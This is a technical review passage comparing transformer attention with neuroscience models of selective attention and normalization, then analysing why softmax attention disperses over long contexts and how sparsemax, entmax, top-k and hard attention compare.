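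Some neurons respond more as if only one of several stimuli were present. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites recordings from category-selective regions of the monkey brain in which, in many cases, a winner-take-all rule fitted the responses to several stimuli and an averaging rule did not. Normalization also predicts this outcome when one stimulus contributes nearly all the suppression, because that stimulus's share of the average is then close to one.

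Lee, Itti, Koch and Braun (1999) modeled attention as strengthening a winner-take-all competition among visual filters, units that respond to particular features such as orientation. Their data were the smallest differences in contrast, orientation and spatial frequency (the fineness of a pattern) that people could detect. According to *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, they could explain these data only by assuming that attention changed the normalizing interactions between overlapping filters.

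In the normalization equation, a larger $n$ would strengthen the competition. If $\sigma$ is zero, two neurons with drives of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.67 and 0.33 when $n$ is 1, and 0.94 and 0.06 when $n$ is 4. Raising $n$ is like lowering the softmax temperature, and it helps whichever candidate is already ahead. The multiplication in Reynolds and Heeger's model can instead help a weaker candidate catch up. A trained attention head can produce the first effect by scaling up all its scores, and the second by learning queries that match particular keys better.

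*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* also reports neural evidence that attention works through normalization. The effect of attention was closely related to how strongly stimuli interacted, and normalization probably produces those interactions. This correlation across recordings supports a shared mechanism but doesn't identify the circuit.

### What the equation leaves out

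The normalization equation gives a response without describing how it develops over time. In the IT recordings, cells for both pictures responded at first, and the response of the distractor's cells fell over the next 200 milliseconds. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes normalization as a computational-level account that different mechanisms could implement. It cites evidence for one of these, recurrent amplification, in which feedback within a circuit boosts weak inputs more than strong ones. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* gives other candidate mechanisms, including inhibition within the cortex and the weakening of synapses between the thalamus and cortex.

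Mysore and Kothari describe models in which evidence for each option builds up until the evidence for one crosses a threshold. In many of these models, the options inhibit one another as evidence builds up. The models account for both which option wins and how long the choice takes. An attention head does the same amount of arithmetic for a near tie as for an easy win, so it has no counterpart to these reaction times.

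The source of the bias differs too. Desimone and Duncan report recordings by Luck and colleagues (1993) in which V4 neurons fired more, even before any stimulus appeared, if the monkey was attending to a place inside their receptive fields. The instruction about where to attend had come minutes earlier, so the bias must have come from memory. Maia and Cleeremans stress the role of the prefrontal cortex, which can sustain such a bias without input and despite distractions. They illustrate this role with a task in which people press one button for an X that follows an A and another button for every other letter. In a model of the task, a prefrontal unit stays active after the A and biases the competition between responses when the X appears.

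In an attention head, the word "it" supplies the query and is also one of the words competing for that query's attention. Earlier layers can write instructions from elsewhere in the text into the residual stream at "it", so the query can reflect a task. But nothing in the attention formula keeps a single template fixed across many competitions, the way the prefrontal bias does in biased competition models.

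The largest difference is that competition in the brain weakens the response to the unselected item, while a word that gets little weight from one query in an attention head stays fully available to other queries. When the monkey chose the other picture, the neurons selective for the distractor remained suppressed until well after the eye movement, so any brain area that receives input from them gets a weaker signal about the distractor.

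Desimone and Duncan allowed for a mechanism closer to an attention head. They distinguished circuits that gate some of a cell's inputs from circuits that gate which cells may fire, and they thought the data of the time were not enough to decide between them. Gating inputs would change what one neuron receives while leaving the neurons that send those inputs active, whereas gating cells would silence the losing representation itself. An attention head only gates inputs. The IT recordings show that the loser's response is suppressed, but they don't reveal which circuit suppresses it.

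### Resemblance without a clear line of descent

The models of visual attention predate the transformer, so they could have inspired it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) traces transformer attention to the cortical principle that a brain must allocate its processing resources selectively, and it presents the major advances in AI as specific neuroscience findings that engineers turned into algorithms.

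Whittington takes the opposite view in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, stating that the transformer "was developed without the brain in mind". König and Negrello (2026) similarly find in *The neuroscience of transformers* that biology plays "at most a peripheral role" in work on transformers. They write that neuroscientists had long modeled attention with multiplication, but mostly in small models for particular tasks. The separation into queries, keys and values had not been a major topic in neuroscience.

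The second view fits the technical record better. Vaswani and colleagues gave technical reasons for scaling the scores and using several heads. Luce's choice axiom of 1959 already divided one option's strength by the total, about three decades before neuroscientists introduced normalization. Selective allocation is so general that it describes almost any mechanism that reads some inputs more than others. It may have influenced the choice of the word "attention", but that does not mean the attention head was derived from biased competition or the normalization equation.

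The word "attention" means different things in neuroscience and machine learning. *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (2024) points out that attention in neuroscience typically concerns single sensory items, while self-attention uses other words in a sentence to interpret the current one. The paper suggests that self-attention could count as a generalization of attention that links items across time.

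A resemblance between a transformer and the brain can be informative even if the transformer's design wasn't derived from neuroscience. Whittington found that transformers with a suitable way of encoding position reproduce the firing patterns of place cells and grid cells, neurons that represent an animal's location, and that these transformers are closely related to existing models of the hippocampus. When two lines of work arrive at similar mathematics separately, a common origin can't explain the similarity, so it has to be justified by what the two systems compute.

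### Looking for attention heads in the cortex

Several recent proposals concern whether the cortex contains something like a transformer. König and Negrello treat each cortical column, a small vertical unit that spans the layers of the cortex, as a token. In their hypothesis, sensory input that rises from the column's middle layer supplies the values, feedback from other areas supplies the queries, and horizontal connections between columns supply the keys. Groups of neurons within a column, which share an input but sample different context, act as separate attention heads. König and Negrello suggest that the cortex and the transformer share a pattern of computation, but do not claim that the cortex carries out the transformer's equations.

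In König and Negrello's account of the competition, a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, fires a burst when a query matches a key. The burst recruits inhibitory cells, which suppress less active neurons in the same column and in adjacent ones. König and Negrello consider this a powerful approximation of softmax, but they concede that it "is unclear" how a brain could compute a softmax over an entire sequence at once.

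That concession limits the analogy considerably. In a transformer without a restricted attention window, a word a thousand positions back shares a denominator with the latest word. Inhibition between neighboring columns would instead give many local denominators, so two distant columns could both win. König and Negrello also describe the result as a "winner-take-all" dynamic, which is stronger selection than softmax at ordinary temperatures.

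They do suggest a biological counterpart to temperature. Cells in layer 6b, the deepest part of the cortex, might adjust how sharply the column selects according to arousal and task demands. This would resemble the stronger competition in the model of Lee, Itti, Koch and Braun, though here it is a proposal about circuitry, not a measured effect.

The roles also aren't entirely consistent. Input to a pyramidal neuron's lower dendrites corresponds to the values in one passage, but to the keys in a later passage about learning. If the same input has to serve as both, the cortical version separates keys and values less than a transformer does.

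Other proposals place the attention head elsewhere. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) suggests that a group of columns in the brain's language regions could form one head, whereas König and Negrello fit several heads inside one column. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) places the heads in the connections between the cortex and the thalamus. Another line of work, which König and Negrello discuss, assigns the normalization to astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that surround synapses. If so, disrupting astrocyte signaling should directly impair the normalization.

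König and Negrello make three predictions and say that finding none of them would seriously challenge their mapping. Neurons within a column should differ more in how they respond when the context is rich than when the stimuli are simple, context should change the gain of some cortical layers more than others, and separate channels of activity should route information between columns. All three concern context-dependent routing, so an experiment could confirm them without finding a denominator that distant candidates share.

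## Why softmax attention loses sharpness as context grows

Each new position that a head can read reduces the weight on all the others, however badly it matches the query. The query at "it" gave "chicken" a score of 2 and a weight of 0.57. If we add 1,000 words that score 0, as "because" did, the weight of "chicken" falls to 0.007. That is still more than seven times the weight of any one new word, but the new words together have almost all the weight.

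Veličković and colleagues call this decline "dispersion" and prove that it occurs in any head whose scores are bounded. In global workspace theory, the strongest content enters the workspace no matter how many weaker ones it competes with. If attention heads disperse at the context lengths people use, they are poor candidates for the mechanism that admits contents to the workspace.

### A ceiling on every weight

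Suppose that all $n$ scores lie between a lowest value $m$ and a highest value $M$, and that these limits stay the same as $n$ grows. The score spread is then at most $\delta = M - m$, and at temperature $T$ every attention weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/T} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

The proof takes one line. The numerator of $p_i$ is at most $e^{M/T}$, and the denominator is a sum of $n$ terms that are each at least $e^{m/T}$, so

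$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{M/T}}{n\,e^{m/T}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

Swapping the two limits gives the lower bound. Because $\delta$ and $T$ are fixed, doubling the number of candidates halves the upper bound on every weight, including the largest.

The ceiling also limits how low the entropy can be. If no weight exceeds $e^{\delta/T}/n$, the entropy is at least $\ln n - \delta/T$, and the effective number of candidates is at least $n\,e^{-\delta/T}$. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that as $n$ grows, the ratio of the entropy to $\log n$ approaches one, the same ratio as for a plain average over all positions.

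Tran, Xue and colleagues (2026) show in *SEMA* that the same result holds when any continuous positive function replaces the exponential. The ceiling on each attention weight is then the ratio of the function's largest value to its smallest, divided by $n$. The exponential makes this ratio large, so softmax tends to disperse at longer contexts than linear attention, a variant that takes less computation and uses the matches between queries and keys without exponentiating them.

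### From one head to a whole transformer

Veličković and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in a deep network stay within fixed limits as the text grows. This isn't obvious, because the scores depend on many layers of computation.

A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so they lie in a bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which stays within the convex hull of those values. These bounds don't depend on the number of tokens, so after any fixed number of layers the queries and keys are still bounded, and so are their dot products. The lemma therefore applies to every head that attends to the whole text. For any threshold $\varepsilon$, all of a head's weights are below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/T}/\varepsilon$.

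The vocabulary need not be finite, since Tran and colleagues need only bounded inputs. But they also show that boundedness is essential. If the $j$-th key gets a score of $\ln(1/j^2)$, the exponentials have a finite sum even over infinitely many keys, and the first key keeps a weight of at least $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61. ALiBi, which encodes position by lowering each score in proportion to distance, also breaks the bound. A head with such a penalty can stay sharp on nearby words, but only by giving distant ones almost no weight.

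The layers must also be continuous. Veličković and colleagues suggest adding discontinuities as one way to avoid dispersion, but a discontinuous layer can still have bounded outputs. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward networks, and the output jumps when the routing switches. If there are finitely many networks and each is continuous, the output still stays within fixed limits, so dispersion still follows.

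The remaining assumptions are easier to break. Softmax becomes hard attention at a temperature of zero, and lowering the temperature as the text grows can also keep the weight on the highest-scoring position high. A head that attends only to a fixed window of positions has a limited number of competitors, so its attention doesn't disperse as the text grows. The pools in divisive normalization would limit competition in the same way if they contained only nearby neurons.

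Attention weights still disperse in a model with residual connections, because adding one bounded vector to another gives a bounded vector. But residual connections limit the effect by preserving each position's own information, so later layers can amplify the differences between positions again. Without them, a fully dispersed layer in a model with no causal mask would output the same average at every position, and all the scores in the next layer would be equal.

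### How long a head can stay sharp

The theorem doesn't give a length at which real models fail. That depends on the spread, which enters through an exponential. The most favorable case for a given spread is one leader at the top and all its rivals tied at the bottom. At temperature 1, the leader's weight is

$$p_{\text{lead}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

Veličković and colleagues measured the spreads in Google's Gemma 2B while it processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across its heads the spread averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. Putting these three values into the formula gives the leader's weight at different lengths:

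| Spread | 100 positions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (lowest) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 5.69 (average) | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 14.78 (highest) | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

An average head can put less than a quarter of its weight on any one of 1,000 positions, while the head with the widest spread could still pick one out of a million. In the larger Gemma 7B, the average spread was similar, at 5.82, but the highest was 32.74, enough for one position to keep half the weight against more than 100 trillion others.

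These are upper limits. In a real text, the other tokens don't all have the lowest score, so the top-scoring token usually gets less attention for the same spread. But the spreads come from a single file, and a head's spread may be wider on a text that contains what it responds to.

Solving the formula for the gap gives the lead $\Delta$ that a candidate needs over equal rivals to hold a weight of $p$:

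$$\Delta = T\left[\ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

At temperature 1, a position needs a score lead of 6.9 to hold half the weight among 1,000 positions and 13.8 among a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth and calls it a steep requirement. It looks less steep than that, because each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to the required lead. Going from the 4,000 tokens of the Gemma test to a million would add about 5.5.

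Training doesn't automatically provide that extra margin. Veličković and colleagues show that the size of the weights in the query and key matrices limits the spread, so a head needs large weights to be sharp. They suggest that noisy training labels discourage such weights. They add that once a softmax is sharp enough for the training texts, the gradient that would widen the spread further may vanish. Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, show that a wider spread also makes the softmax output more sensitive to changes in its input, which weakens their theoretical guarantees for how well the model learns and generalizes.

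### Finding the largest item in a set

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, but fell to 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Guessing would give about 10%. The attention weights concentrated on the highest-priority items in small sets, but became more even as the sets grew.

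Dispersion can't account for all of this decline. When priorities are uniformly random, the expected gap between the top two is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384, so the top item in a larger set has closer competitors as well as more of them. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that on large sets the wrong item can get the highest score. Dispersion can't cause that error, because it never changes the ranking.

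Irrelevant positions can therefore together outweigh the leading position, or a single one can overtake it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate failures. Adding irrelevant positions makes it likelier that one of them gets a high score by chance, but the softmax denominator can also grow when none of them does.

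Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion is enough to eventually cause errors in a head followed by a continuous classifier. Their proof compares a set containing one large item and many copies of a small one with a set containing only the small ones. As the sets grow, the large item's weight falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and the head returns the same vector for both. The classifier then gives both sets the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The proof holds even if the large item's weight falls more slowly than the others', as long as it falls to zero.

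They looked for the same effect in Gemma 2B by asking it for the maximum of increasingly long sequences, and found that the entropy of its first-layer heads rose. This is weaker evidence, because the highest possible entropy, $\ln n$, rises too, and a head that is useful because it averages over the text should spread its weight. The entropy curves don't show that a head the model needed to find the maximum had stopped working.

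### Many weak rivals or a few strong ones

We can't infer from a limit at infinity what happens at 32,000 tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether length alone hurts at such sizes. Each text contained one sentence of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended with a question about it. Liu surrounded the evidence either with neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with statements in the same format, some of which gave a different code for the same river.

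With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When competing statements replaced the filler, it answered only 11 to 21% correctly. Most of the harm came from statements about the same river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were at least 97% accurate when there was no such statement and 25 to 52% accurate when there was at least one.

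For each model, Liu picked the eight attention heads that gave the evidence the most weight in a short text and tracked the average share of their attention that went to it. Depending on the model, this share was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short text and fell to 0.17 to 0.31 when competing statements filled the context. The logarithm of the share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while the logarithm of context length explained 2 to 8%.

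However, contradictory statements make the question ambiguous, so even a model with perfectly sharp attention would give the right code less probability. A reader who divided belief evenly between two codes would give each a half. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, one rival typically cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of its earlier value, and six or more cut it to about 3%. These losses are larger than an even split would produce. Liu didn't intervene on the attention weights, so the link between them and the errors is a correlation. In texts with no contradiction, the weights explained only 2 to 10% of the small variation that remained.

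*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured score leads at 128,000 tokens in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information. On average, the passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer.

These leads can be put into the softmax formula. Suppose there are $N$ distractors as long as the relevant passage, and a fraction $h$ of them are on its topic. If all tokens in a passage have the same score, the relevant passage gets a share of

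$$\frac{1}{1 + N\left[(1-h)\,e^{-\Delta_{\text{easy}}} + h\,e^{-\Delta_{\text{hard}}}\right]}$$

With 1,000 distractors and leads of 8.5 over filler and 2.5 over on-topic distractors, the middle of the measured ranges, this share is 0.83 when all the distractors are filler. It falls to 0.49 when 1% of them are on topic, 0.11 at 10% and 0.01 at 100%. Accuracy followed a similar curve. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline had occurred by the time a tenth of the distractors were hard.

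But another of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation. They shortened contexts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either on-topic passages or random Wikipedia passages, and accuracy improved about equally. When they removed the random passages, about 26,000 tokens of on-topic text remained. If those tokens dominated the denominator, removing the rest should have helped little. Random passages may compete harder than the filler sentence did, or length may do harm in some other way. Liu also found that adding 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59.1% to 36.0%.

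The lemma limits the weight of a position, and one content can occupy many positions. If a fixed fraction $f$ of the positions carry the same fact, all with the top score, and the rest are at the bottom, their joint weight is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

With the average Gemma spread of 5.69 and 1% of positions carrying the fact, the joint weight is 0.75 at any length $n$, even though each copy's weight falls towards zero as $n$ grows. A topic that runs through a whole document can therefore keep a large share of a head's attention weight, while a detail mentioned once can't. The joint weight suits a comparison with the workspace, where contents compete and positions don't matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns, for a related reason, that benchmarks with strong, repeated cues make the required margin easy to reach.

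### Changing the temperature with length

Lowering the softmax temperature sharpens attention but can reduce accuracy. When Gao and colleagues lowered it to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B after training, accuracy got worse at every proportion of hard distractors. They think this happened because the rest of the model had adapted to a temperature of 1. A lower temperature also magnifies errors in the attention scores. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* warns that it can make an attention head put most of its weight on a distractor that happens to resemble the evidence.

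The adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues is more selective. It computes the attention weights once, measures their entropy, and uses a fitted curve to choose a temperature, never above 1, for a second pass. This raised accuracy in the maximum-retrieval task from 70.1% to 72.5% on 512 items, from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but small, as we would expect if close rivals cause many of the errors.

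The same curve didn't work well when they applied it to Gemma 2B only after training, on a benchmark in which the model carries out algorithms such as sorting. Numbers in this benchmark often span several tokens, so a head shouldn't focus on just one. When they fine-tuned the model with the adaptive temperature, it did better on nearly all of the thirty algorithms. They still call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem applies to it.

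Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ does change the limit, because the lead then grows at the same rate as the lead required. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) illustrates this with a transformer that must report whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. The first position scores 1 and the others score 0, so the first position's ordinary weight is $e/(e+n-1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With the scores multiplied by $\ln n$, its weight is $n/(2n-1)$, which is always above one half. In a translation test, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, but it helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones.

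*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adds a scaling parameter $c$, so the scores are multiplied by $c \ln n$. A candidate with a lead of $\Delta$ over equal rivals then gets a weight of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - c\Delta}}$$

If $c\Delta$ is above 1, the weight approaches one as the text grows, and if it is below 1, the weight still falls to zero. The scaling therefore prevents dispersion only when the lead is large enough, and it can't help a candidate that isn't ahead. Models trained with this method from the start generalized best to longer texts, and switching already trained models to it gave some improvement. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the logarithmic factor but replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. It credits Su (2021) with pointing out that the factor helps keep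 entropy steady across lengths.

Differential attention instead computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other, which may cancel weight on irrelevant positions. Tran and colleagues show that the difference still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, because the weights in both sets do. Veličković and colleagues also doubt that subtracting after the softmax can undo dispersion. Cancellation could still improve the contrast between relevant and irrelevant positions, which the $1/n$ bound doesn't measure.

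### A test at a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, connect dispersion to task failure more directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of 256 documents and output the code identifying the one that answers a query. On a standard set of search queries, the model's first choice was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens).

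They then split the attention output of one late layer into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. The right document's part fell from 0.91 of the output's size at 500 documents to 0.19 at 2,500 and 0.01 at 10,000, while the whole output shrank by only 36%. At 10,000 documents, later layers therefore received a vector made almost entirely from irrelevant documents.

Two changes recovered much of the loss. Scaling the scores by $\log n$ raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Letting only the 256 highest-scoring documents into the later layers raised it to 18.8% without changing the softmax formula. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that crowding in the denominator caused much of the failure. Adding a learned constant to the denominator, which can only lower the weights of real documents, gave an accuracy of just 2.5%.

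Some of the failures probably also came from single documents outscoring the right one. The right document's scores fell as the collection grew. According to the paper's text, at least one head in the late layer ranked the right document first for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. However, the results table lists almost 100% for the same measure at every size, which is hard to reconcile with the text, so it remains uncertain how much each kind of failure contributed.

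Published attention measurements for large deployed models don't cover contexts as long. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that the report on Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, gives benchmark scores but no attention diagnostics. Kimi K3 also uses global attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, so a theorem about stacks of global softmax heads doesn't describe the whole model.

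Gollapudi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model from Google, on their documents, and its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. They present this as the same collapse, but they had no measurements of Gemini's attention. Their comparison system turns the query and each document into separate vectors and picks the closest document, so no document can dilute another's weight. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, presumably because a larger collection contains more documents that closely resemble the right one. Gemini's accuracy fell only slightly more, so these similar documents could explain most of its decline.

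## Sparse and hard attention as true selection

Softmax never gives a candidate a weight of exactly zero, so people who want a short list of outcomes commonly choose a threshold and drop the values below it, as Martins and Astudillo (2016) note in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Their alternative, sparsemax, calculates a threshold from the scores and gives every candidate below it a weight of zero.

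### Letting the scores set the threshold

Any division of attention among three words is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle gives one word all the weight. The scores 2, 1.5 and 0 that "chicken", "road" and "because" received from the query at "it" are a point outside this triangle, because they add up to 3.5. Sparsemax returns the point in the triangle that is closest to the scores:

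$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - s\rVert^2 \quad \text{where } p_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The closest point often lies on an edge, where one weight is zero, or at a corner, where two are. Softmax always gives a point inside the triangle. Martins and Astudillo show that finding the closest point comes down to subtracting one number, $\tau$, from every score and replacing any negative result with zero:

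$$p_i = \max(0,\ s_i - \tau)$$

The weights must add up to one, so $\tau$ is the sum of the kept scores minus 1, divided by the number of words kept. If all three words were kept, $\tau$ would be 0.83, but "because" scores less than that and is dropped. With the other two, $\tau$ is 1.25, so "chicken" gets a weight of 0.75, "road" gets 0.25 and "because" gets 0.

The survivors also compete differently than they do in softmax, where a rise in one score takes weight from the others in proportion to what they have. Here, when the score of "chicken" rises slightly, all the other survivors lose the same amount of weight, so the weakest reaches zero first. "Chicken" has all the weight once its score is 1 higher than that of "road". The gap in this example is 0.5, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles it to 1, while softmax gives "chicken" all the weight only in the limit of zero temperature.

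### Entmax, top-k and hard attention

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called α-entmax. Each member chooses the weights that maximize

$$\sum_i p_i s_i + H_\alpha(p)$$

The first term rewards putting weight on high scores, and $H_\alpha$, a generalized entropy, rewards spreading it out. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary entropy and the result is softmax, while $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax. Ordinary entropy rises infinitely steeply as a weight leaves zero, so even a hopeless candidate gets a little. When $\alpha$ is above 1 the slope at zero is finite, and a candidate with a low enough score isn't worth including. For these values the weights are

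$$p_i = \big[\max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)s_i - \tau\big)\big]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $\tau$ again makes them add up to one. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the halved scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, and $\tau$ is about 0.179. Subtracting it and squaring gives 0.674 and 0.326, and "because" falls below the threshold.

Top-k attention keeps the $k$ highest scores, discards the rest and usually applies softmax to the ones it kept. Hard attention is softmax at a temperature of zero, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate. It matches top-k with $k = 1$, except that candidates tied for the highest score share the weight equally.

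| Method | "chicken" | "road" | "because" | Score that "because" must exceed to get any weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | none |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Top-2 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Top-1 or hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All of these methods except softmax eliminate losers, as Maass's winner-take-all gate does. Only hard attention meets Mysore and Kothari's requirement of a single winner, and only when there is no tie. Sparsemax removes candidates that are clearly behind but still blends those that are close. If two candidates score 10 and 9.9, it gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which are only slightly further apart than softmax's.

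The methods also differ in how many positions they select. Top-k has a fixed capacity, so it selects $k$ positions even if only one is relevant, and it excludes the next-highest-scoring position however close its score is. The number that sparsemax and entmax select depends on the scores.

### When entmax avoids dispersion

Adding 1,000 words with a score of 0, which took nearly all the softmax weight away from "chicken", changes nothing under sparsemax or 1.5-entmax, because the new words are below the threshold and don't enter the sum. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, work out how large a lead this takes. Suppose that $k$ positions share the top score and all the others are lower by $\Delta$. Only the leaders get any weight, $1/k$ each, if

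$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{k^{-(\alpha - 1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

To see why, assume that only the $k$ leaders get nonzero weight. Each has a weight of $1/k$, which puts the threshold $k^{-(\alpha-1)}$ below their scaled score, $(\alpha-1)$ times the top score. The other positions' scaled scores are at least $(\alpha-1)\Delta$ below the leaders', so they get zero weight if $(\alpha-1)\Delta \geq k^{-(\alpha-1)}$. This condition doesn't depend on $n$, the total number of positions. A single leader needs a lead of 1 under sparsemax and 2 under 1.5-entmax to take all the weight. Under softmax, the lead needed to hold a given share of the weight grows with $n$.

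If a single highest score has a lead $\Delta$ that is too small to exclude its equal rivals, its weight under $\alpha$-entmax approaches $[(\alpha-1)\Delta]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ as the number of rivals grows. With 1.5-entmax and a lead of 1, it therefore keeps at least a quarter of the weight however many rivals there are, whereas under softmax its weight would approach zero.

Gao and colleagues measured a lead of 2 to 3 over passages on the same topic. That would be enough for 1.5-entmax to exclude those passages if the scores stayed the same. But the model learned its scores under softmax, and training with entmax would probably produce different ones.

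The guarantee depends on a gap in the scores, and a growing context can fill that gap with nearby scores. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Under sparsemax, the top candidate then gets a weight of about $\sqrt{20/n}$, which is 0.14 among 1,000 candidates and 0.004 among a million. This is far more than the roughly $10/n$ it gets under softmax, but it still falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore claim only that entmax *can* stay concentrated. Their bound on its entropy requires the number of positions with nonzero weight to grow more slowly than the text.

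### Tests on longer sequences

Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The tasks included looking up the values that belong to given keys, reversing a sequence and sorting one. They compared softmax, softmax with its scores scaled by $\log n$, top-k with $k = 32$, and 1.5-entmax. They also tested ASEntmax, a version of 1.5-entmax that multiplies the scores by $1 + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each query, and $\gamma$ can be negative. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each model answered entirely correctly.

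| Method | Lookup, 4,096 tokens | Lookup, 65,536 | Reverse, 128 | Reverse, 256 | Sort, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax scaled by $\log n$ | 98.3 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-k | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7 | 9.3 | 86.0 | 28.5 | 57.8 |
| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 79.7 |

Exact zeros help with reversing and sorting, where both kinds of softmax fail at twice the training length, though none of the methods could sort 512 tokens. Exact zeros don't explain the result on lookup, where plain entmax does worse than softmax at 4,096 tokens. Scaling alone doesn't explain it either, since scaled softmax reaches only 26.7% at 65,536 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the adaptive version's advantage to correcting a problem that softmax doesn't have. The range of random scores widens as their number grows,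 so entmax at a fixed temperature may exclude too many tokens. A head can correct this by learning to soften its scores in longer texts.

Results with larger models were also mixed. The team trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on texts of 16,000. In the simpler of two tests that hide a fact in filler text, models found the fact 0.8% of the time with softmax, 1.2% with plain entmax, 75.2% with scaled softmax and 97.4% with ASEntmax. Scaling accounts for most of the improvement. Entmax's zero weights mattered more when the models predicted the text of scientific papers. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 12.7 with softmax, 12.3 with scaled softmax and about 10 with either kind of entmax.

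Some of this advantage may come from ignoring distant text rather than from selecting relevant content. In all these models, half the heads lower each score in proportion to distance. Under entmax, that penalty creates a hard window, and every position outside it gets a weight of exactly zero, whatever it contains. The other heads have no distance penalty and can still select by content anywhere in the text.

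### Why a hard choice is difficult to train

Training adjusts a network by measuring how a small change in each parameter would change the error. With hard attention, a small change in a score normally has no effect on the output. If the score for "road" rises from 1.5 to 1.6, "chicken" still wins with 2, and the output stays the same. If "road" passes 2, the output jumps to "road". The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so when a head selects the wrong word, the gradient doesn't show which score to raise. Veličković and colleagues report that training large transformers with hard attention tends not to work well.

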